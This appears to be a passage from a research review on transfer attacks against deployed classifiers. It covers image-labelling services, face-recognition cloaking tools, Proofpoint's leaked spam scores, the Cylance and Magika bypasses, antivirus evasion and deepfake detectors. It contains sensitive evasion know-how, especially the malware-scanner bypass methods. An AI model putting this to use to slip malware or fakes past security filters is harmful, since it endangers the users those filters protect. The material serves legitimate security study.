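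Attackers are also commonly advised to make the surrogate more confident in its mistake. In CW2, the setting κ controls how far the wrong class's raw score must exceed the next highest. Raising κ often failed to help on the services, partly because raw scores have no fixed scale. Doubling all the scores doubles the gap without changing any decision. The gap between the two classes' probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1, was a much better predictor of transfer.

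Mao and colleagues also dispute Liu and colleagues' claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer. Their evidence is that every service had a matching rate above zero. This is weak evidence, because Liu and colleagues chose target labels far in meaning from the correct ones, whereas Mao and colleagues treated whichever class the surrogate chose, out of only ten, as the target. Some unaltered photographs might also have matched the wrong class, especially through broad labels.

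### Higher rates in 2025

Attacks have succeeded much more often in more recent tests on labelling services, though many of these tests used very few photographs. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), three attacks computed on a vision transformer succeeded against Baidu on 76% to 86% of photographs and against Aliyun on 74% to 80%. The test used 50 photographs, all correctly classified beforehand, so the difference between 78% and 86% is four photographs, too few to show that one attack is better than another.

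*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports the accuracy of four Chinese services under attack. The table shows its results for GRA, a transfer attack from 2023. The last column gives the success rate these results imply on photographs that each service got right before the attack, assuming the attack never corrected a wrong answer.

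| Service | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 25.3% | 69% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 17.5% | 63% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 14.6% | 70% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 34.2% | 47% |

By this test's scoring, Tencent and Baidu correctly labeled fewer than half of the unaltered photographs. Counting every wrong answer as a success would raise the attack success rate on Tencent from 63% to 82.5%. The best attack depended on the service. A method from 2018 did worse than GRA on average but better on Huawei, where it reduced accuracy to 25.0%.

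Scoring rules still differ between studies. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 photographs to attack Baidu's service, which recognises over 100,000 categories, and scored the answers in two ways. An attack passed the easier test if the top label was wrong, and the harder test only if all of the top five labels were wrong.

Better attacks probably account for much of the rise since 2022, because Mao and colleagues used basic methods and surrogates trained on little data. Attackers also have a wider choice of surrogates. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used only CLIP, a public OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, to attack image search engines. It reports a general success rate of 84% on Baidu, around 70% on the shopping sites Taobao and JD, and 53% on Google. There is less evidence on attacks that try to make Google's labelling service return a particular label.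 *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows examples that produced the chosen label, including one that Google Cloud Vision labelled an American lobster with a confidence of 0.89, but gives no success rate.

Some high success rates come from attacks that also query the target. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on 50 photographs against Baidu. It computes a perturbation on a surrogate, then refines it with a limited number of queries to the service. The 92% is therefore not a pure transfer rate, though many of the photographs fooled the service before the queries ran out. *GreedyPixel* (2025) and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) rely on queries instead of transfer. The first was tested on Google and Amazon, and the second on Google, Tencent, Baidu and the labelling service Imagga.

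Query limits slow down attacks that query the service many times, whereas a transferred example needs only one request. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. At those rates, an attack that needed 20,000 queries per image, the number GreedyPixel used in some laboratory tests, would take almost 17 hours on the free tier and 33 minutes on a paid one.

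### How Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs

A face recognition service compares faces instead of sorting them into fixed categories. A network called a feature extractor turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To identify someone in a new photograph (the probe), the service searches its stored photographs (the gallery) for those with the closest embeddings.

Fawkes, which a University of Chicago team released in July 2020, and LowKey, which followed in January 2021, both alter the gallery. Users run their photographs through the tool before posting them online. A company that collects these photographs stores misleading embeddings, so an ordinary picture of the same person, such as one from a security camera, should not match them. This is data poisoning, because the person alters the stored data rather than the image the service later has to identify. It still depends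 on transfer, because the tools must compute the changes on surrogates.

Fawkes picks a photograph of someone else and shifts the user's embedding towards it, while limiting the visible change. LowKey only pushes the embedding away from where it was. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, designed it to attack four feature extractors at once. Leaving out scaling factors, it looks for the altered photograph x′ that maximises

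Σᵢ ( ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ) − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here fᵢ is the i-th extractor, and A finds, crops and aligns the face, as a commercial service would. G blurs the image slightly, so the second term rewards changes that survive blurring. LPIPS estimates how different the two photographs look to a person, and α is the weight on that estimate.

Using several surrogates made the results more consistent. When only one extractor was attacked, the right person was still among another extractor's 50 closest matches for 1.5% to 53% of probes, depending on the pair. With the four-model attack, the range for extractors outside the ensemble was 2.4% to 4.2%. However, all the extractors were trained on the same data, which makes this test easier than an attack on a commercial service.

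### Tests on Amazon and Microsoft

For the commercial tests, Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, and protected all the gallery photographs of 100 of them. When testing Amazon's service, they added a million photographs of other people to the gallery. They left these out for Microsoft's Azure Face because it updates its model on the uploaded gallery, which must consist of known people. The table shows how often the services identified the protected people. "Top 50" means the right person was among the 50 closest matches, which is often sufficient for police compiling a list of suspects.

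| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery | Gallery altered with Fawkes | Gallery altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, top match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

LowKey's results are much stronger than any Mao and colleagues obtained on Amazon's object labels. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but LowKey had the advantage of altering every stored photograph of a person. It also traded off visible damage against success instead of keeping to a fixed perturbation budget.

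The results for Fawkes contradict its developers, who had reported complete success against Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese service Face++. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the developers' commercial tests used a gallery of only 50 photographs. The services return a similarity score, so the choice of how high a score counts as a match can also affect the results. *Face-Off* (2020), an earlier test on the same three services, rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the common threshold.

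### What happened when Microsoft changed its model

Another possible reason for the discrepancy is that Microsoft's service had changed. In January 2021, Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, tested version 0.3.1 of Fawkes on Azure Face. They took 101 photographs of one of themselves, altered 70 of them and uploaded these along with photographs of 40 other people. They then asked the service to identify the person in the remaining 31, and it succeeded on all of them at every strength of Fawkes. Its average confidence fell from 96.6% with unaltered photographs to 79.3% at the highest strength, which left visible blue spots on the face. Although the test involved only one person and they could not find out what threshold Azure used, Fawkes would be very unlikely to fail on all 31 photographs if it nearly always worked.

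On 28 January the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had significantly changed its model. Their experiments suggested that the new model had been trained to resist the released version of Fawkes. The team soon updated the tool in response, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*.

An ordinary upgrade to Microsoft's service may have been enough to defeat Fawkes, without Microsoft targeting it. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey on seven public feature extractors, ordered by the date when everything needed to build each one was available. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate on only one extractor, the one it used as its surrogate. They did not test the commercial services.

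Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, attacked a newer surrogate extractor and caused a 100% error rate on it. It also worked on several older extractors but failed against MagFace, which was published a month before the update. LowKey defeated MagFace but not a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to recognise faces. That model misidentified protected users only 16% of the time, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 8%.

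### Why a published photograph must also fool later models

Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the user can't alter it again, but the company can keep changing its model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in which, each round, users post photographs altered with the best tool available and the company collects them. As soon as the company has a model that resists the tools of some earlier round, it can rely on the photographs from that round and ignore all newer ones. Faces change slowly, so photographs of someone aged 20 can still identify them at 30. A tool therefore has to work against every model released for years afterwards.

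Updating the tool doesn't restore the protection. The new version of Fawkes had worked perfectly against one extractor. But when a user had altered half of their photographs with the old version and half with the new one, that extractor made errors only 6% of the time, because it could match the user to the older half. Many people also have unaltered photographs online from before these tools existed, and in the team's tests a single unaltered photograph greatly reduced the protection.

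A company that doesn't want to wait can run the photo-altering tools itself. The team ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of 265 people and trained an extractor to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. The extractor then recognised other protected users about as often as unprotected ones. A separate detector identified altered photographs with over 99% accuracy. To avoid losing accuracy for ordinary users, the company can use its most accurate model first and switch to the resistant one only when the first finds no close match.

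Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, was more optimistic in 2020. He told UChicago CS that there might be short-term countermeasures but that such tools would matter in the long run. His optimism could still be justified for someone who has no photographs online yet and needs only short-term protection, but it is hard to see how it could be for photographs that a company stores indefinitely.

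Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested how adversarial examples age on ImageNet. They computed PGD attacks at 16/255 on four networks available by 2015 (GoogLeNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50) and tried the results on later ones. These are some of their results:

| Target network | Date | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
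| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The attack still lowered the 2020 vision transformer's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they go too far in calling it nearly ineffective against later models. Age also doesn't fully explain the results, because the 2019 network did much worse than the 2018 one, and the networks differ in design and training data.

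Someone attacking a live classifier is in a better position than someone protecting old photographs, because the provider has to commit to a model first. If an update makes stored adversarial images less useful, the attacker can compute new ones on newer surrogates. Even the adapted CLIP model that resisted LowKey was vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

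## Mail filters, malware scanners and on-device classifiers

In 2019, two security researchers used scores leaked by Proofpoint's spam filter to build a surrogate, and what they learned from it worked on the real filter. Attackers of the Cylance malware scanner and Apple's NeuralHash needed no surrogate, because both companies had put the model on customers' devices. Attacks mostly fail without leaked scores or a copy of the model. In two large tests from 2026, general-purpose attacks developed on other models evaded commercial antivirus products about a fifth of the time or less on average.

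### Leaked scores at Proofpoint

Proofpoint Email Protection filters a company's incoming mail. It wrote a spam score into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Under some settings, these scores could reach an outside sender. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), Pearce and Landers released sets of scored messages and the code for training a copy of the filter on them. They presented the work at DerbyCon that September in a talk titled *42* (2019).

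An attacker can learn more from scores than from the bare labels that Papernot and colleagues worked with in 2016, because scores show how far a change moved a message towards the threshold even if the verdict stayed the same. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's record of the flaw, insights from a surrogate trained on the filter's scores let an attacker write emails that get better scores. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise by researchers at the firm Silent Break Security and reports that the live system did not detect their malicious emails. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces this entry. Neither record gives a success rate, so the case shows that findings from a surrogate transferred to a product in use, but not how often this happens.

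Proofpoint disputed the importance of the flaw in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), rating it 3.7 out of 10, or low. It said that the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its model continuously and separately for each recipient, which would make a copy trained on a batch of old scores much less useful. But an interim score can still affect the final decision, and Proofpoint acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection. It advised customers to adjust a setting that stops the scores from reaching outsiders, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers altogether without weakening the filter.

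### Models on the customer's device

Cylance sold an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network, which ran on the customer's computer. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019) described how two researchers recovered the model from the product and found that it gave a lot of weight to features that are easy to change without affecting how a program runs. When they made the same addition to each of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as harmless. The score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999 on a scale from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless).

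Cylance had encrypted the model, but this gave little protection because a product that works offline must contain the key to decrypt it. Anyone with a copy can study the program for as long as they like and run the scoring code on any number of files without the vendor noticing. Scrambling the code only slows this down. The two researchers, who said they were not AI experts, told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up had taken about a week. They had chosen Cylance partly because it was easy to download, after failing to get hold of a competitor's product.

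They also never computed a gradient. With access to the model's internals, they could look for a feature that was influential and easy to change. The bypass was therefore a white-box attack only in the broad sense that it relied on knowing those internals.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal and defeated only one part of the product in certain circumstances. The company added checks for manipulated features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center notes that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in the company's own tests, and argues that even at that rate an attacker would need little effort. It dates the patch to 21 July, three days after the disclosure. It also warns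 that the remaining features almost certainly still allow tampering, and that the same approach would probably work on other machine-learning products.

The evidence on the fix is mixed. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that they could not check the business edition. The same month, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing firm hired by the company, had tried the original technique and some others on the updated business product, which blocked every altered file. The announcement does not give the number of files.

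Apple's NeuralHash is a neural network that turns a photograph into a 96-bit code, which is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use it to compare photographs bound for iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse. Within two weeks, a developer found a version of the network already in the phones' operating system and published a way to extract it. Others soon used it to make pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code, which raised the possibility of false alarms about innocent photographs.

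Apple replied that this was not the final version. It added that an account would need about 30 matches before anyone at Apple could look at the pictures, and that a second, independent hash on its servers would check them before a human reviewer did. The second hash would have turned a white-box attack into a transfer attack, because an innocent picture made to match on the phone's network would also have had to match on a network that the attacker could not see. It would not have stopped someone from altering a prohibited picture so that the first network missed it. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, so nobody tested the second hash in use.

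### Gmail's public file-type model

A company can also publish its model deliberately. Google released Magika, a network that identifies a file's type, and used the same parameters in Gmail to choose which specialised malware scanner examines an attachment. If Magika misidentifies a malicious file, the file may go to a scanner that is not equipped to recognise it. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind measured how much Gmail would gain by keeping its version secret (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial*).

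Using Magika's public parameters, the team made it misidentify 90% of test files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, while keeping the files valid. With Gmail's permission, they also sent one altered malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. The Gmail test favoured the attacker because the team had chosen a PDF that popular scanners already missed. They also had to get past Gmail's other checks separately, using a method that could stop the file from opening normally on some computers.

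They then simulated a secret model by retraining Magika from a different random starting point. They tested 1,130 files of 113 types, ignoring whether the altered files would still open. With ten changed bytes, attacks made on one such surrogate succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the white-box attack. The models shared a design and similar training data, so the randomness of training alone blocked more than half of the attacks. Crawford and colleagues found something similar with photographs, where very small changes often exploit quirks of a single network.

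The protection didn't last against an attacker with more computing power. Attacking more surrogates together raised the success rate toward that of the white-box attack. Secretly changing which parts of a file the model reads also helped at first, but attacks using an ensemble of up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading slightly different parts, again succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model was trained against ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it was trained against 15-byte changes.

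The defence that worked best scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more. This leaves enough structure for the model to learn from, but the patterns depend on the key, so a surrogate trained with another key learns different ones. Against this defence, an attack developed on 512 surrogates succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, because changing that many bytes at random can also cause misclassification. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues note that it does not stop an attacker who obtains the key or queries the real model many times.

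### Transfer to commercial antivirus products

Commercial malware scanners have proved harder to fool than classifiers that researchers run themselves, between which attacks can transfer well. For such research classifiers, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports transferability scores of up to about 0.8. It also finds that the single-step sign method transferred better than iterative attacks, as it often does on images.

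*PhantomCall* (2026) altered Windows malware to evade public research classifiers. Its best version succeeded 85% to 100% of the time against the models it had been developed on. The team then scanned 5,029 of the altered files with four antivirus products, installed in April 2026, and did the same with 5,029 files from an earlier attack called MalGuise. The table shows the share that each product failed to detect:

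| Product | PhantomCall | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Norton | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| Microsoft Defender | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| ClamAV | 74.3% | 74.8% |

ClamAV is a free scanner that looks for known byte patterns, called signatures, and has no machine-learning component. *PhantomCall* suggests that ClamAV did poorly because the alterations happened to break some of those patterns. If so, the attack succeeded against ClamAV for reasons unrelated to any weakness it shares with the classifiers. The percentages may also include malware that the products would have missed without the alterations.

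A surrogate trained on the product's own answers does not necessarily help. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, trained a separate surrogate for each of 11 antivirus products, including Microsoft Defender, Kaspersky and ClamAV, using about 200,000 malicious and harmless programs. The surrogates agreed with the products on 97.4% of test files. Yet when the team used them to guide two general-purpose attacks, the altered files evaded the products much less often than that agreement might suggest:

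| Attack | Average evasion rate | Lowest and highest, by product |
|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 9.4% | 1.8% to 35.6% |
| MalGuise | 20.9% | 5.3% to 55.2% |
| Tailored to each product | 83.8% | 75.0% to 92.5% |

MalGuise succeeded against Microsoft Defender 19.0% of the time with a surrogate built for that product, not much more than the 15.8% in the *PhantomCall* test, which used public classifiers. The results for ClamAV differed far more, with 6.4% in the first test and 74.8% in the *PhantomCall* test. The two tests used different samples, and the ClamAV results may differ because it already missed many of the newer files in the *PhantomCall* test.

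The general-purpose attacks failed because a surrogate and a product can give ordinary files the same verdict for different reasons. Yang and colleagues found that for 93% of the malware, a product's verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. Surrounding those bytes with harmless-looking material may fool a surrogate that classifies the file as a whole, but the product still detects them. The tailored attack used surrogates also trained to predict where the decisive bytes were. Training them required an average of 66.5 queries to the products per malware sample, which was practical because the team ran the software on its own machines without query limits.

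When the team rescanned the same altered files seven months later with newer versions of seven products, the tailored attack's evasion rate had fallen by an average of only 7.3 percentage points. The tests only scanned files at rest, so the products might still have caught some of the malware when it ran.

Tests from 2023 used VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines. Their results vary widely:

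- In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), the most successful attack evaded nine products 19% to 67% of the time, with an average of 44%.
- In *URET* (2023), alterations to 38 malicious files lowered the engines' average detection rate from 82% to 58%.
- In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), two attacks trained on a public classifier evaded leading products only 2.3% and 2.6% of the time, while random alterations averaged 11.7%.

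The last result suggests that a surrogate may contribute little to high evasion rates like those in the other two. But an earlier test found the opposite. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) sent 200 malware samples to 70 engines and reported that random additions lowered detection only slightly, whereas optimised ones transferred to commercial products.

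### Why malware attacks transfer less well

Unlike an altered photograph, an altered program may not run, because changing even one byte can change an instruction. Attackers can therefore make only changes that preserve the program's behaviour, and these may not be the ones that would best fool the target. Even careful methods break some files. *PhantomCall* checked 1,706 of its evasive files and found that 8.6% no longer behaved like the originals. In a check of 48 files by Yang and colleagues, MalGuise broke about 19%.

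Malware attackers have more freedom in one respect. Nobody checks whether a program's bytes look natural, so there is no obvious perturbation budget. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GAMMA's additions averaged more than three times the size of the original file, so the low success rates are not simply due to small changes.

Attackers also don't know what the product measures. It might be a file's raw bytes, the functions it imports from the operating system, the text inside it or the way its parts call one another. In the DREBIN experiments on Android apps, the researchers gave the attacker the right list of features. Against a commercial product the attacker has to guess, and an attack on the wrong features may leave everything the product measures unchanged. *PhantomCall* gives this as the main reason for its low success rates, since its attack changed the program's structure but not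 its text or imported functions.

Most products combine several detectors, and a file has to get past all of them. If three detectors each missed 30% of altered files independently, only 2.7% would escape all three. Real detectors miss some of the same files, so the benefit is smaller, but it is why both Skylight Cyber and the CERT Coordination Center recommended using machine learning alongside older methods. The arrangement of the detectors matters as much as their number. Gmail had several specialised scanners but used Magika to select which of them scanned each file, so one misclassification could keep a file away from the scanner most likely to catch it.

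## Sixty deepfake detectors compared

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid fooled a leading detector of computer-generated images using a surrogate they had trained themselves. They changed each pixel value by at most one of its 255 steps. Later tests also found high transfer rates, mostly between similar detectors. When Mamede and colleagues compared 60 detectors in 2026, a fake altered to fool one detector fooled another only 7% or 20% of the time on average, depending on the attack. But for 64% of the fakes, at least one version made with a pool of less closely matched surrogates fooled the target detector.

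### One detector, with and without access

Carlini and Farid attacked a ResNet-50 detector. Its developers had trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from the image generator ProGAN, and it also recognised images from ten other generators. Carlini and Farid measured its area under the ROC curve (AUC) at about 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing gives 0.5.

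With full access to the parameters, they cut the AUC to 0.0005 without changing any pixel value by more than 1/255. They also cut it to 0.085 by pasting the same square of noise, covering 1% of the image, onto every fake.

For the black-box attack, they trained a ResNet-18 on real and ProGAN images. It was a clearly worse detector than the target, with an AUC of 0.85, and unlike the target it was not pretrained on ImageNet. Adversarial examples made on it, again with a limit of 1/255, cut its own AUC to 0.003 and the target's from 0.96 to 0.22. An AUC of 0.22 means that the target rated the altered fake as more authentic than the real image in 78% of pairs.

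Transfer at such a small budget is surprising, since Crawford and colleagues found that most successful examples at 1/255 exploit a quirk of one network. But this detector was unusually sensitive. Carlini and Farid could fool it with changes about a tenth the size of those needed for an ImageNet classifier. When they averaged the perturbations for 2,000 fakes, they saw a regular pattern aligned with JPEG's 8-by-8-pixel blocks. They suspected a flaw in the training data had caused it but had not confirmed this. If so, the surrogate may have learned the same flaw, because both models were trained on ProGAN images.

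### Winners of a detection contest

In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) attacked four detectors from the top three entries to the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public contest to spot videos with swapped faces. Each detector finds the face in a video frame, crops and resizes it, and passes it to a convolutional network. The entries used different face finders, so the same perturbation could be slightly shifted or rescaled from one network's input to another's.

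To allow for this, the team also optimized attacks to survive random shifts, resizing and added noise. This method, expectation over transformation, replaces the loss on the image with the average loss over randomly transformed copies of it. The table shows how often each attack flipped a correct verdict, first without the transformations and then with them. The test used 100 fake and 100 real videos and a budget of 16/255.

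| Surrogate | Seferbekov, EfficientNet-B7 | NTech Lab, EfficientNet-B7 | Team WM, Xception | Team WM, EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seferbekov, EfficientNet-B7 | – | 59.5% → 89.0% | 57.0% → 72.5% | 38.5% → 62.0% |
| NTech Lab, EfficientNet-B7 | 94.0% → 99.0% | – | 66.5% → 72.0% | 49.5% → 76.5% |
| Team WM, Xception | 13.0% → 49.0% | 12.5% → 33.5% | – | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| Team WM, EfficientNet-B3 | 21.0% → 46.5% | 15.5% → 35.0% | 22.0% → 47.5% | – |

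The average rose from 38% to 61%. Some of the gain probably came from larger perturbations, which averaged about 3.4 brightness steps instead of 2. The attack stopped as soon as it fooled the surrogate, and perturbations had to be larger to survive the transformations.

Attacks transferred best between the two EfficientNet-B7 detectors, even though they came from different teams. Team WM's two networks used the same face finder, but without the transformations, attacks made on one fooled the other at most 22% of the time. This suggests that the network's design matters more than the face finder. But as Mamede and colleagues point out, the four detectors differed in several ways at once, so the test can't separate the causes.

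Neekhara and colleagues also made universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that can each be added to every frame of any video. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could download and use one. At a magnitude of 40/255, which is visible, the patterns transferred between 20% and 94.5% of the time.

### The design of the larger test

Mamede and colleagues built detectors that differed in three controlled ways:

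- **Backbone**, meaning the network's design. Three were convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three were vision transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).
- **Pretraining.** Before learning to detect fakes, each network had learned either to classify ImageNet photographs or to recognise faces.
- **Training data.** The fakes showed swapped faces, faces with someone else's expressions, entirely generated faces or edited faces. A fifth training set combined all four.

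Six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets give 60 detectors. Each can serve as a surrogate for the other 59, which makes 3,540 ordered pairs. The team took 2,000 fakes produced by 36 techniques and used two methods to attack each detector with every fake, trying to make the fake pass as authentic within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Each detector outputs a probability p that the image is fake and calls it fake if p is at least a threshold τ. The attacks worked on the margin between the two:

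m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A negative margin means that the detector accepts the image as authentic.

One of the two methods was AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness. The version used here combined three kinds of attack, none designed to transfer to other models: a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, a search for small changes that cross the decision boundary, and a random search.

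The other was a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which the CW2 attack on commercial services also belongs to, combined with expectation over transformation. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

E[ max( m(T(x + δ)) + κ, 0 ) ]

Here T is a random transformation that rotates the image by up to 3 degrees, shifts and rescales it by up to 3%, and adds faint noise. The constant κ, set to 1, makes the attack continue past the decision boundary. With a threshold of 0.5, a transformed copy adds to the loss until the surrogate's probability of "fake" falls to about 0.27. Both the extra margin and the transformations should help the example work on other models.

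### Average transfer rates

The white-box success rate, measured on the detector each attack was computed on, was 99.78% for AutoAttack and 99.96% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Against the other detectors, their average success rates were 7.21% and 19.52%, respectively. These rates count only fakes that the target had detected before the attack.

The averages include many detectors too weak to deploy. The mean AUC was 0.753 on a mixture of all four kinds of fake and 0.626 on fakes from another dataset. Most of the detectors had trained on a single kind of fake, and their mean AUC on that kind was 0.931, but the attacked images covered all four kinds. A weak detector may catch an unfamiliar fake only narrowly, which would make its verdict easy to reverse, so stronger detectors might give different averages.

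The team also trained each of the 60 configurations only once. Retraining alone blocked many attacks on Gmail's file-type model, so it is unclear how much of the difference between two individual detectors is due to chance, or how well attacks would transfer to a retrained copy of the surrogate. Chance has less effect on averages over hundreds of pairs. None of the targets was a commercial product.

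### What the surrogate and target share

Comparing all pairs of detectors that share a backbone with all pairs that do not would be slightly unfair, because only pairs with different backbones can share both pretraining and training data. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs only within matched groups.

For example, one group contains every pair in which the surrogate had ImageNet pretraining and trained on swapped faces, while the target had face-recognition pretraining and trained on edited faces. Of the 36 pairs in this group, six share a backbone and 30 do not. The team subtracted the average success rate of the 30 from that of the six, did the same in the 89 other usable groups, and averaged the differences. They treated the other characteristics in the same way:

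| Shared characteristic | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under Carlini–Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
| Architecture family only | 3.73 points | 7.12 points |

The last row covers pairs with different backbones and shows the gain when both backbones are convolutional networks or both are transformers. All eight gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The ranking of the larger gains also stayed the same when the team left out any one backbone or training set.

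The gains are large compared with average rates of 7% and 20%. Under the Carlini–Wagner method, attacks built on one detector fooled others with the same pretraining 27% to 33% of the time, and those with different pretraining 6% to 12% of the time. An attacker who picks the wrong pretrained network as a starting point may therefore rarely succeed.

Attackers can often guess that starting network, because many developers begin with the same few public models. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a detector keeps weaknesses from its pretraining through later training. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate this effect, since the two groups also differed in learning rates and usually in how they scaled pixel values. Some of the gain may come from sharing those settings.

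Shared training data matters much more under the Carlini–Wagner attack than under AutoAttack. Mamede and colleagues think AutoAttack may exploit how a particular design responds close to the original image, while shared data may lead different designs to learn the same fragile features. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because an adversarial example that still works after shifts and noise can't depend much on exact pixel positions.

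Most Carlini–Wagner attacks failed to transfer even when one detector's training data included all of the other's. The detectors trained on all four kinds of fake had seen every image that the face-editing detectors had seen, yet attacks between these two groups succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time. The rate was 24% to 34% between the detectors trained on all four kinds and those trained on any one of the other three.

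No group of detectors made consistently better surrogates than another. Attacks built on transformers did not reliably fool convolutional networks more often than attacks built on convolutional networks fooled transformers. The all-round detectors had no clear advantage over the specialised ones, but this estimate is very uncertain. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it ranges from a 15-point disadvantage to a 17-point advantage.

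### When at least one surrogate works

Mamede and colleagues calculated two versions of the multi-source upper bound, which requires only one success from the pool. The looser version allows all 59 other detectors as surrogates. The strict version excludes any surrogate that has the target's backbone or whose training data includes all of the target's fakes, to represent an attacker who can't reproduce either.

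| Surrogates allowed | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with transformations | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, averaged over all 59 | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best of all 59 for each image | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best of the strict pool for each image | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

A small example shows how low individual rates can produce a high bound. Suppose five surrogates each make an adversarial version of ten fakes, all of which the target caught before:

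| Surrogate | Fakes that get past the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 20% |
| B | 2 and 3 | 20% |
| C | 5 | 10% |
| D | 6 and 7 | 20% |
| E | none | 0% |

The average success rate is 14%, but six of the ten fakes (1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7) get past the target in at least one version, so the upper bound is 60%. To reach that bound with only one version of each fake, an attacker would have to choose surrogate A for fake 1, B for fake 3 and C for fake 5. The attacker can't tell which to choose by testing on the surrogates, because nearly every example fools the model it was made on. Choosing at random gives the 14% average, and always using the best surrogate gives 20%.

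If the target gives an answer for each upload, the attacker can try one version after another. The strict pool contains 30 surrogates for a specialised target and 40 for an all-round one, so two attacks produce 60 or 80 versions of each fake. This is far fewer than the thousands of queries that some query-only attacks need, although a service might notice dozens of nearly identical uploads. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who needs a convincing fake portrait, but not a particular one, doesn't need adversarial examples. Such an attacker could upload different portraits until one passed, which would take ten attempts on average against a detector that catches 90% of fakes.

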